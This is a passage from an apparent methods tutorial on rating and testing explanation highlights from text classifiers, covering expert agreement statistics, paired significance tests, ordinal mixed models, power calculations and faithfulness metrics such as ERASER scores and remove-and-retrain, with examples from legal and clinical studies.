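If one expert's rating has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k experts' ratings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For three experts and r = 0.5, this is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The formula follows from the definition of reliability as the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the displayed explanations. If these differences and the disagreement between experts each contribute a variance of 1, one rating has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging three ratings keeps the variance between explanations but cuts the variance from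 disagreement to a third, so the reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

| Reliability of one expert | Mean of 2 | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Experts needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 2 |

The first row is realistic. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026), five clinicians rated answers to patients' questions, and the intraclass correlation for a single rating was 0.109. The formula predicts 0.38 for the mean of all five, and the paper reports 0.379. Reaching 0.8 would take 33 clinicians, so improving the question or the instructions first would be wiser.

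These numbers apply to the rating of a single display. An average over 40 cases is much less noisy, so researchers who need only that average can often use fewer experts. They still need more than one, because adding cases doesn't correct for how strict an expert is. If lawyers' strictness typically varies by half a step, one lawyer's average will typically be off by half a step, whether the lawyer rates 40 cases or 4,000. With four lawyers, the error falls to about a quarter of a step.

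The formula also assumes that the experts err independently. Three lawyers from the same office may share a mistaken view of Article 3, and averaging their ratings keeps the mistake even though the coefficients are high. The formula also treats every difference of opinion as error. If half the lawyers rate a display 2 and half rate it -2, the mean is 0, which doesn't represent any lawyer's opinion.

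### An expert's agreement with herself

The coefficients can also compare an expert's first and second ratings of the same displays. This matters because two experts can't agree closely if neither agrees with herself. Under the usual assumption that noise is random, dividing the correlation between the experts by the geometric mean of their self-correlations estimates how well their opinions would agree without noise:

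$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}}$$

*r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two experts, and the other two are each expert's correlation with herself. Suppose the experts correlate at 0.55. If each correlates with herself at only 0.60, the corrected value is 0.92, so they hold nearly the same opinions but apply them inconsistently. If each correlates with herself at 0.95, the corrected value is 0.58, and most of the disagreement is a stable difference of opinion. Clearer instructions or a calmer schedule might help the first pair, but probably not the second.

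If an expert remembers her first ratings when she rates the same explanations again, the correlation between her two sets of ratings will be too high, and her disagreement with other experts will seem to reflect differences of opinion more than it does. A long interval between the ratings helps, but the law may change in the meantime, so a lawyer may be right to rate the same explanation differently the second time.

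### How far experts agree about relevant text

Experts can agree on a decision without agreeing on the passages that support it. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, gave five legal experts from a law school 56 judgments of the Indian Supreme Court with the stated decision removed. Working separately, the experts predicted each decision and marked the sentences that explained their prediction. Their accuracy ranged from 89% to 98%, and Fleiss' kappa for the predictions was 0.82. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee and colleagues, 1999) reviews this and other extensions of kappa to several raters.

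The experts differed more in which sentences they marked. Experts 1, 3 and 4 marked both the substantive law and procedural questions such as a lower court's jurisdiction, and differed mainly over whether to include facts. Experts 2 and 5 often marked only the minimum that led to the decision. The first group would probably find the second group's highlights insufficient, and the second group might find that the first group's highlights include a lot of unnecessary text.

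Malik and colleagues measured agreement between experts with several text-overlap scores, none of which corrects for chance. The highest value, 0.91, was between experts 2 and 4, who belong to different groups. That score divides the shared text by the smaller of the two selections, so a short selection that lies almost entirely inside a long one gets a high value, however much else the long one contains. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset of Indian cases with explanations by two legal experts, also uses an overlap score, ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. Such scores rise when experts mark more text. For example, two experts who each marked a random 40% of a judgment would share about 40% of their marks.

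On the same 56 judgments, which model does better can depend on which expert it is compared with. Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, calculated how far the attention of several models was from each expert's marks. The table shows the results for two models trained on Indian legal texts, where lower values mean a closer match.

| Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
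|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InLegalBERT | 44.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| CustomInLawBERT | 43.7 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 40.5 |

InLegalBERT is closer to three experts and CustomInLawBERT to two. A study with only expert 5 would have found a clear advantage for CustomInLawBERT, and one with only expert 2 would have found a clear advantage for InLegalBERT.

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) had two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the Strasbourg court. For each article the applicant invoked, the experts predicted whether the court had found a violation and marked the text that supported their prediction. Kappa, calculated word by word and excluding stopwords, averaged 0.24 across the 76 case-article pairs. It ranged from -0.03 to 0.56 and exceeded 0.4 for only 13 pairs.

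The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. If these averages described a single case, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that both experts marked about 150 of the same words, compared with 65 expected by chance. They would agree on 80% of all words, but mostly on words that neither had marked. The low kappa is not mainly due to the difference in length, because kappa would be about 0.85 if the shorter selection lay entirely inside the longer one.

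Xu and colleagues found that agreement was most clearly lower when the experts lacked information about the complaint. Average kappa was at most 0.15 for complaints under Article 6, which has many parts, and for secondary complaints missing from the court's database. For the remaining pairs it was at least 0.26. The experts said they needed to know which part of Article 6 the applicant relied on and which complaint was the main one. Agreement was also lower in cases with more paragraphs. The tests treat the 76 pairs as independent, although many come from the same case, so they probably overstate the certainty of these results.

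Two other findings are harder to interpret. Agreement between the experts was about 0.34 when the judges had been divided, compared with 0.22 when they had not. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law on those questions had become settled by the time the experts read the cases. They also report higher agreement when the experts predicted different outcomes, and explain that lawyers may pick the same facts but interpret them differently. However, the paper describes the variable for this comparison as 1 when the predictions were the same, which would reverse the result, so its direction is uncertain.

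*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2026) labelled sentences from hospital notes as essential, supplementary or not relevant to a patient's question. Clinicians reviewed 3,450 labels and kept 2,653 (77%). A second reviewer kept 2,874 of the clinicians' labels (83%, although the paper gives 84.7%). The most common change in both rounds was from essential to supplementary, so many of the disagreements were about how important a sentence was, not whether it was relevant. The reviewers saw the existing labels, which probably made them agree more often than if they had started from unlabelled text.

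Agreement also depends on the question. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (2026), radiologists who rated summaries of scans agreed most about conciseness, but alpha was only low to moderate overall, even among doctors with similar backgrounds. The raters of newspaper comments in Jayaram and Allaway's study agreed even less about irrelevance than about sufficiency. A questionnaire can therefore have a good overall coefficient even when agreement on one of its questions is close to chance.

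### Professional disagreement and careless rating

An agreement coefficient can be equally low whether two lawyers read Article 3 differently or one of them was tired. Xu and colleagues classify disagreements by cause. Some come from the material, such as a provision that allows several interpretations, a confusing account of the facts, or missing information about the complaint. Others come from the annotators, who differ in training and experience, may change their minds over time, or may be careless. Xu and colleagues expected little carelessness because they worked closely with their experts, but they didn't measure it.

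Repeating some displays and including random ones as controls can help a rating study distinguish careless ratings from professional disagreement. Careless ratings should be scattered over all kinds of cases and change when the expert sees the same display again. Professional disagreement should be stable, and it often follows a pattern, as when one lawyer always gives lower ratings to displays that omit procedural facts. An expert who gives several of the random displays a 2 for sufficiency has probably stopped reading.

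The most direct way to find out why two experts disagree is to ask them. When their ratings differ by two steps or more, both can look at the display again, without seeing each other's answer, and explain their rating in one sentence. For example, a display might mark "police", "beat" and "fainted" but leave out "handcuffed", and two lawyers might rate its sufficiency 1 and -1. If the second lawyer writes that she overlooked "beat", her rating was a slip. If she writes that force against a person already under control is the centre of the complaint, the lawyers disagree about the law, and looking again won't resolve it.

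Researchers should keep the ratings experts gave before discussing a case and calculate agreement from those, since later ratings are no longer independent. They can exclude careless ratings by a rule fixed in advance, such as a limit on how many controls an expert can fail, but not because an expert disagrees with the majority. When experts disagree for professional reasons, the study should report how many found the highlights sufficient and why the others did not.

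## Analysing the ratings

When an expert rates the same cases under two models, each case provides its own comparison. Subtracting one rating from the other removes whatever the two have in common, such as the expert's strictness and the difficulty of the case. The result is one difference per case. Suppose a lawyer rates the sufficiency of ten displays from a plain classifier and ten from a deconfounded one (all the numbers are invented):

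| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | -2 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deconfounded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |

The deconfounded model gains 0.7 steps on average, with seven gains, two losses and one tie.

**The sign test** uses only the direction of each difference and drops the ties. If the models were equally good, each of the nine changes would be a gain or a loss with equal probability, like a coin toss. Two or fewer losses would then occur in 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 of the 512 possible sequences. Doubling this allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction:

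$$p = 2 \times \frac{46}{512} \approx 0.18$$

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so this one isn't.

**The Wilcoxon signed-rank test** also uses the size of the differences, ranking them from smallest to largest regardless of sign. The seven one-step differences share ranks 1 to 7, so each gets the average, 4. The two two-step differences share ranks 8 and 9, so each gets 8.5. The ranks of the gains add up to 5 × 4 + 2 × 8.5 = 37, and those of the losses to 2 × 4 = 8. Of the 512 ways to assign signs to these ranks, 29 give the losses a sum of 8 or less, so p = 2 × 29 / 512, or about 0.11.

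*Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, recommends the signed-rank test over the sign test whenever a variable can be expressed as a number. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, object that ratings only look like numbers. The signed-rank test ranks the differences between ratings, so it assumes that a move from -2 to 0 is larger than a move from 1 to 2. If the top rating is harder to reach than the others, it could be relabelled 4 instead of 2. This keeps the ratings in the same order but raises the signed-rank p-value in the example from 0.11 to 0.21, while the sign test's p-value stays at 0.18.

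Researchers commonly assume that the steps on a rating scale are equal, often without saying so. In 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found that 319 of 527 tests on ordered ratings treated the steps as equal. With one expert and two models, the sign test is the safer main analysis, although it can miss an improvement that consists of a few large gains and many small losses.

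Dropping ties can make a small effect look like the largest possible one. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, describes the probability of superiority, the share of pairs in which one condition does better, and repeats the advice to report it both without ties and with each tie counted as half. If six of 40 displays improve and 34 stay the same, the probability of superiority is 100% without ties and 57.5% with them.

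### What the court study's averages leave open

T.Y.S.S and colleagues published only the average ratings for their 40 cases, but these are enough to recover the totals:

| Rating | Plain | Deconfounded | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40 × 0.150 = 6 | 40 × 0.550 = 22 | 16 |
| Irrelevance (higher is better) | 40 × 0.475 = 19 | 40 × 0.625 = 25 | 6 |

Very different sets of ratings produce a net gain of 6:

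| Changes among the 40 cases | Sign test |
|---|---|
| One case gains 4 steps and one gains 2 | p = 0.50 |
| 6 cases gain 1 step | p = 0.03 |
| 8 gain 1 step, 2 lose 1 | p = 0.11 |
| 23 gain 1 step, 17 lose 1 | p = 0.43 |
| 14 gain 1 step, 2 lose 4 | p = 0.004 |

The published averages are therefore not enough to tell whether the irrelevance rating improved. In the first row, two displays account for the whole difference. In the last row, the improvement is widespread, but two very bad displays offset most of it in the average.

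The evidence for sufficiency is better. If no case moved by more than one step, a net gain of 16 could come from anything between 16 gains with no losses and 28 gains with 12 losses. Even 28 gains with 12 losses gives p = 0.017, so every pattern in this range would be significant. If some cases moved further, the result might not be significant. For example, four cases that each rose from -2 to 2 would also add 16 points, but with p = 0.13.

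T.Y.S.S and colleagues used a paired t-test for their comparison with gold highlights, but they reported no test or spread for the ratings. A paired t-test compares the average difference with the spread of the differences, so the standard deviation of the 40 differences would have let readers check whether the gains were significant. The sufficiency gain would be significant if the standard deviation was below about 1.25, and the irrelevance gain if it was below about 0.47.

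To let readers judge for themselves, a paper should report:

- for each question and each expert, a five-by-five table of how many cases received each pair of ratings under the two models;
- the numbers of gains, losses and ties, with a measure of the effect's size and its confidence interval;
- the name of the test, how it treats ties, and which comparison the researchers had chosen as the main one before they saw the data;
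- a file with one row per rating that gives the case, the expert, the model, the position in the session and the number of marked words.

The first item takes up little space and is enough to calculate every test described so far.

### When an average misleads

Averaging the ratings treats every one-point step on the scale as equally valuable. On the sufficiency scale proposed earlier, 0 means that an important fact is missing and 1 means that only minor facts are missing. Suppose a lawyer can use a display only if it contains all the important facts. One model's displays get 1, 1, -2 and -2, and another's get 0 four times. The averages are -0.5 and 0, so the second model looks better, but the lawyer can use half of the first model's displays and none of the second's.

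*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows more generally that averaging ratings can reverse a person's true preference. Standardising each rater's scores does not prevent this, because it shifts and stretches the whole scale without correcting unequal steps between ratings.

Researchers can check whether the ranking of two models by average rating depends on the width of the steps by calculating, for each step, the share of each model's displays that reached at least that step. If one model's share is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more, it has the better average however wide the steps are. If the shares cross, as they do in this example, the ranking depends on the widths, and the researchers should show the full distributions instead of relying on the average.

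### Ordinal mixed models

With several experts, a separate sign test for each one gives no overall result, and pooling all the ratings into one test would treat three experts' ratings of the same display as three independent cases. An ordinal mixed model can analyse all the ratings together without treating them as independent, and it does not assume that the points on the rating scale are equally spaced.

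It supposes that the expert has a continuous impression of each display, which nobody can observe, and that cutpoints divide this impression into the five ratings. An impression below the first cutpoint produces a -2, one between the first and second produces a -1, and so on. In one common version:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \Phi\left(\tau_k - \beta x - u_{\text{rater}} - v_{\text{case}}\right)$$

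Here *τₖ* is the cutpoint above rating *k*, and *Φ* gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. *x* is 0 for the plain model and 1 for the deconfounded one, so *β* is the improvement in standard deviations of the impression. *u* is how generous the rater is, and *v* is how favourable the case is to any model. Both displays of a case have the same *v*, so the analysis keeps the benefit of pairing.

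An example without the rater and case terms shows how the cutpoints work. Suppose the plain model's 40 displays received the five ratings, from -2 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 10 and 6 times. The average is 0.15, as in the court study, but the distribution is invented. Since 10% of the ratings are -2, and 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below -1.28, the first cutpoint is -1.28. The others follow from the cumulative shares of 30%, 60% and 85%. An improvement of *β* = 0.36 then predicts the last column:

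| Rating | Plain | Upper cutpoint | Deconfounded, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 10% | -1.28 | 5% |
| -1 | 20% | -0.52 | 14% |
| 0 | 30% | 0.25 | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 1.04 | 29% |
| 2 | 15% | none | 25% |

The predicted average is 0.55, so with this distribution the published gain in sufficiency corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation. In practice, software estimates the cutpoints and the improvement together from all the ratings.

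The basic model assumes that the improvement is the same at every cutpoint. This would be wrong if deconfounding removed the worst displays without increasing the number of excellent ones. Syiem and Velloso describe tests of this assumption and extensions that relax it. Experts can also differ in how much they prefer one model, so the analysis should let *β* vary between experts if there are enough of them. Three experts are too few to estimate well how much lawyers in general vary, so it is better to show each expert's result as well.

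Schuff and colleagues used this kind of model to analyse crowd workers' ratings of coloured words, replacing the single shift *β* with curves. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) extended the model to test whether neighbouring words change how people read a highlight.

Many researchers still use linear mixed models, which have the same rater and case terms but treat ratings as ordinary numbers. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians judged three types of explanation for five synthetic patients on a scale from -2 to 2. Feature attributions improved the clinicians' reported understanding of the model by 0.18 more than either of the other types. But ratings for the third patient were 0.20 lower than for the first, so the choice of patient mattered about as much as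 the type of explanation. If each type had been shown with different patients, the study could not have separated the two effects.

Choosing an ordinal model instead of a linear one can change which effects are significant. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study of about 100 people who learned a puzzle in virtual reality under four conditions. The original analysis of averages found no significant effects on nine workload questions, while the ordinal models found two, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.037. However, comparing three conditions with the fourth on nine questions makes 27 comparisons, and one or two of these would fall below 0.05 by chance. The reanalysis therefore does not show that the two effects are real.

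### Keeping the two ratings apart

Adding the two ratings would hide the trade-off between covering more evidence and marking less irrelevant text. In the earlier invented example, where one classifier's displays marked 5%, 15% or 40% of a text, the sums are 0, 1 and 1. The last two displays would count as equal, although the 15% display is compact with a minor omission and the 40% display is nearly complete but mostly irrelevant. Which is better depends on the use. A lawyer who checks a prediction against the file may want every supporting fact, while a busy clinician may not. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 clinicians preferred an attribution display that showed only the few most important features to one that showed them all.

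Reporting the two ratings separately also helps researchers tell whether a model has improved or only moved along this trade-off. The deconfounded court classifier highlighted longer stretches of text than the plain one. If it had marked more text without selecting it better, its irrelevance rating should have fallen. The average rose slightly, which favours the model even if the rise is due to chance. A more suitable goal for such a comparison, set in advance, is that sufficiency improves and irrelevance worsens by no more than, say, a quarter of a step. Researchers then need a confidence interval for the irrelevance difference that excludes a larger loss. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a real loss.

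Asking two questions also creates two opportunities for a false positive. If the researchers will claim success when either rating improves, they should test each at the 2.5% level. If they require both to improve, they can test each at the usual 5% level.

Even two separate averages can hide a trade-off within cases. Sufficiency and irrelevance may improve in the same 15 cases, or sufficiency may improve in some cases while irrelevance improves in others. Researchers can see which happened from a small table that counts the cases where both ratings rose, both fell, or one rose while the other fell.

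### Three radiologists and two sets of clues

In *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for a single overall rating. Their small language model, PECertainty, reads the summary of a radiology report and classifies how certainly the summary states that a patient has or does not have a blood clot in the lungs. They compared its explanations with those of GPT-3.5, a much larger model they had trained for the same task.

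PECertainty's primary clues were the top quarter of words by integrated gradients, and its secondary clues were the next quarter. GPT-3.5 received the summary and the certainty label, with a prompt to name primary and secondary clues. Three radiologists rated the clues from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and a separate Wilcoxon signed-rank test for each radiologist compared the ratings of the two models' clues.

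| Radiologist | Smaller rank sum | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.00006 |

All three radiologists preferred GPT-3.5's clues. These figures are consistent with each radiologist having about 20 reports on which the two ratings differed. If so, the rank sums in the other direction were around 200 or more, so the preference was strong as well as significant. Testing each radiologist separately also shows that the result doesn't depend on one person's taste.

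The preference does not show that GPT-3.5's clues are more faithful. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 the label, so it only had to find words that support it. The comparison also changes both the classifier and the explanation method, so either could explain the difference.

The rule for marking words may explain much of the result, because it colours half the words in every summary, however few of them matter. If a summary has 40 words and six of them express the certainty, at least 14 of the 20 coloured words are irrelevant, even if the scores rank all six at the top. GPT-3.5 had no minimum number of clues to name. Separate ratings would have helped identify the cause. A good rating for sufficiency with a poor one for irrelevance would have suggested a problem with the cutoff, while a poor rating for sufficiency would have suggested a problem with the scores. A fairer comparison would use both methods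 to explain the same PECertainty predictions and mark the same number of words.

### How many cases to rate

A study's power is the probability that its test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of the population prefers one to the other. A test with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 detects it only about 30% of the time.

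Significant results from small studies also exaggerate the effect. With 25 people, the sign test is significant only if at least 18 (72%) favour the same system. Since the true share is 65%, every significant result in favour of the better system overstates its advantage.

The number of cases needed for a sign test on paired ratings depends on how many cases change and what share of the changes are gains. The table gives rounded numbers for 80% power at the 5% level. The last column assumes that 40% of the cases are ties.

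| Share of changes that are gains | Changed cases needed | Cases to rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 330 |
| 65% | 90 | 150 |
| 70% | 50 | 85 |
| 75% | 30 | 50 |
| 80% | 20 | 35 |

A study with 40 cases, like the one by T.Y.S.S and colleagues, can therefore reliably detect only a lopsided improvement. Larger samples are common where raters cost little to hire, but may not be enough either. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 rated texts per study and argues that most such designs are too small to detect small differences between models.

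An ordinal mixed model has no simple table, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Adapted to highlights, the procedure is:

1. Choose the smallest improvement that would matter, for example *β* = 0.36.
2. Take the cutpoints and the variation between experts and between cases from a pilot, or assume several plausible values.
3. Generate artificial ratings for a planned number of experts and cases.
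4. Run the planned analysis on them and record whether it finds a significant improvement in the right direction.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of successes is the power.
6. Change the numbers of experts and cases until the power is high enough under all the plausible values.

The improvement in the first step should be based on what would matter to users rather than on the pilot's result, which is too noisy to plan with.

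Researchers also have to divide a fixed budget between experts and cases. If every expert rates every case under both models, the standard error of the average difference is approximately:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{expert}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{C} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{RC}}$$

*R* is the number of experts and *C* the number of cases. The first two variances measure how much the difference between the models varies from expert to expert and from case to case. Suppose they are 0.1 and 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and the budget allows 160 pairs of ratings. One lawyer with 160 cases gives a standard error of 0.33, four lawyers with 40 cases give 0.21, and ten lawyers with 16 cases give 0.22. Even with four lawyers, the true difference would have to be about 0.6 steps for 80% power, more than the court study's gain of 0.40 in sufficiency.

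## Automatic faithfulness metrics and their own faults

However many experts rate a display, their ratings can't show whether the classifier used the marked words. Researchers usually test this by removing words from the text and running the classifier again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets with human highlights, defined the two scores that have since become standard. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to its original prediction, the scores are:

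$$\text{sufficiency metric} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{highlights alone})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness metric} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without highlights})$$

Suppose the court classifier outputs 0.90 for a violation on the full text, 0.75 on the highlights alone and 0.60 on the text without them. The sufficiency metric is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and lower is better because the highlights should preserve the prediction. The comprehensiveness metric is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and higher is better because the prediction should weaken without the highlights. Both metrics use the output for the class that the classifier predicted, even if the court decided otherwise, so they also work for wrong predictions.

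DeYoung and colleagues suggest turning attribution scores into highlights by marking as many tokens as people marked on average in the same dataset. They also average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and call the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

### The blank text as a reference point

A drop of 0.15 means little without knowing how far the probability could fall. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore also run the model on a blank text. If the court classifier outputs 0.50 for a blank text, the full text adds 0.40, which they call the null difference. They reverse the sufficiency metric so that higher is better, treat negative differences as zero, and rescale both metrics:

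$$\text{Suff} = 1 - (0.90 - 0.75) = 0.85 \qquad \text{Suff}_{\text{blank}} = 1 - (0.90 - 0.50) = 0.60$$

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.625$$

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.75$$

The highlights alone recover 62.5% of the gain from a blank text to the full text, and removing them from the full text eliminates 75% of that gain.

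The correction matters most when a model has a strong default. Carton and colleagues studied a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Annotators had marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", and this empty highlight scored 0.971 for reversed sufficiency because the model also predicts "no attack" for a blank text. Similarly, if a court classifier outputs 0.85 for a blank text, a display without any marks would have a raw sufficiency metric of only 0.05, which looks excellent, but a normalised one of 0. Normalised scores are fragile in such cases, though. With a null difference of 0.05, an accidental change of 0.02 in the classifier's output moves them by 0.4.

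Papers use different versions, and even differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) records only whether the predicted class changes, and averages over many lengths. The table applies the three versions to the example at a single length, assuming that the classifier predicts a violation above 0.50.

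| Version | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.15 (lower is better) | 0.30 (higher is better) |
| Normalised by the blank text | 0.625 (higher is better) | 0.75 (higher is better) |
| Change of predicted class | 1 (higher is better) | 0 (higher is better) |

In the last row, the same highlights get the best possible sufficiency score and the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because 0.75 and 0.60 both count as "violation". The metrics' names also vary, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity".

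### Texts unlike anything in training

The court classifier was trained on complete fact sections, but the sufficiency metric runs it on fragments such as "police beat fainted". Its output may reflect the strangeness of the fragment more than the evidence in it. Removing the highlighted text causes a milder form of the problem because it leaves broken sentences.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how large this effect can be for images. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. New networks trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from missing information.

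The effect also appears in text, though it is smaller. When Carton and colleagues gave classifiers only the words that people had highlighted, those trained on such extracts were more accurate than those trained on full texts in four of six datasets, but the gain was significant in only one. Some highlights had therefore looked insufficient partly because the model had not been trained on text in that form.

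A partial remedy is to compare the result with removing the same number of random words. If the court classifier outputs 0.80 after random deletions, then 0.10 of the 0.30 drop would have happened anyway. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that conclusions can depend on this comparison. They trained classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on others. Faithfulness scores often rose on the unfamiliar reviews, contrary to their expectation. The table gives normalised sufficiency (higher is better) for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews.

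| Highlights | Yelp reviews | Sentences from film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scaled by gradients | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Random words | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients seem to have become much more faithful on film reviews, but the scores for randomly highlighted words rose even more, so the method lost its small advantage over them. Scaled attention's advantage shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the rising scores misleading and recommend judging every method by the difference between its score and that of random highlights.

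### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose a test that avoids unfamiliar inputs altogether. They call it remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30%, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

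An experiment with artificial data shows the advantage of retraining. Only four of 16 features carried information, and a deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues then found, on three large image datasets, that integrated gradients and two other common methods identified informative pixels no better than random choice.

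But the new network isn't the one that the attribution method explained. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than how well it finds the features a particular model uses. Suppose a court classifier relies only on "March" and is right in 70% of cases, while a classifier that used the evidence would be right in 80%. A faithful method marks "March". With "March" removed, a new classifier has to learn from the evidence and reaches 80%. An unfaithful method marks the evidence. With the evidence removed, a new classifier relies on "March" and reaches 70%. Accuracy is lower after the second removal, so ROAR ranks the unfaithful method higher.

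Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of repeated information is removed. If the facts report a beating twice, a method that marks only one report may seem to have marked nothing useful. Hooker and colleagues therefore repeat the test with different shares of the input removed, up to 90%, and look for sudden drops in accuracy.

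### How much to remove, and what to put in its place

With most models, highlighting more of the text improves both metrics, which *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes as their natural behaviour. If everything is highlighted, the highlights alone are the full text and the text without them is blank, so both normalised scores are 1. Neither metric can therefore replace an expert's irrelevance rating.

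Carton and colleagues look for irrelevant words by removing random words from the highlights and measuring how quickly sufficiency and comprehensiveness get worse. If most highlighted words are irrelevant, both change slowly. If the highlights are repetitive, comprehensiveness falls quickly while sufficiency hardly changes. For example, when two reports of the same beating are highlighted, removing one hardly affects sufficiency because the other is still there, but the removed report becomes part of the unhighlighted text, where it supports the prediction again. This test can reveal words that the model doesn't need, but a lawyer may consider those words essential.

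Averaging over several lengths avoids having to choose one, but researchers average over different sets. Suppose one method's highlights for one case give these drops in probability (all the numbers are invented):

| Share of tokens removed | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

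The average is 0.20 over the five lengths that DeYoung and colleagues use, and 0.23 over the 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% lengths that Chrysostomou and Aletras use. It is 0.32 over the lengths from 10% to 50% in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how removing parts of language models affects explanations. A reader who compared these averages across papers would infer a large difference in faithfulness when there is none.

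Removing a word requires deciding what "missing" means. Researchers can delete the word, replace it with a special mask token or set its embedding to zero. Deleting "not" from "the police did not beat the applicant" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, whereas masking it leaves a visible gap, and a classifier may respond differently to each. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) concludes that no single definition of a missing feature fully captures a model's behaviour.

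Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured the effect of this choice for language models that name the three factors behind their own decisions. In tests on two models, replacing the first-named factor with a very different value changed the decision 61.5% of the time on average, and blanking it changed the decision 53.1% of the time. For the third-named factor, the figures were 32.2% and 25.4%. The type of replacement thus affected the size of the scores but not the order of the factors. These factors are fields and passages of the input rather than single tokens, so the result may not apply to highlighted words.

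The replacement can also favour one attribution method. If a comprehensiveness metric removes a single token in the same way as the deletion method, that method always gets the best possible score, because the metric repeats the calculation that produced the ranking.

### Comparing models by their scores

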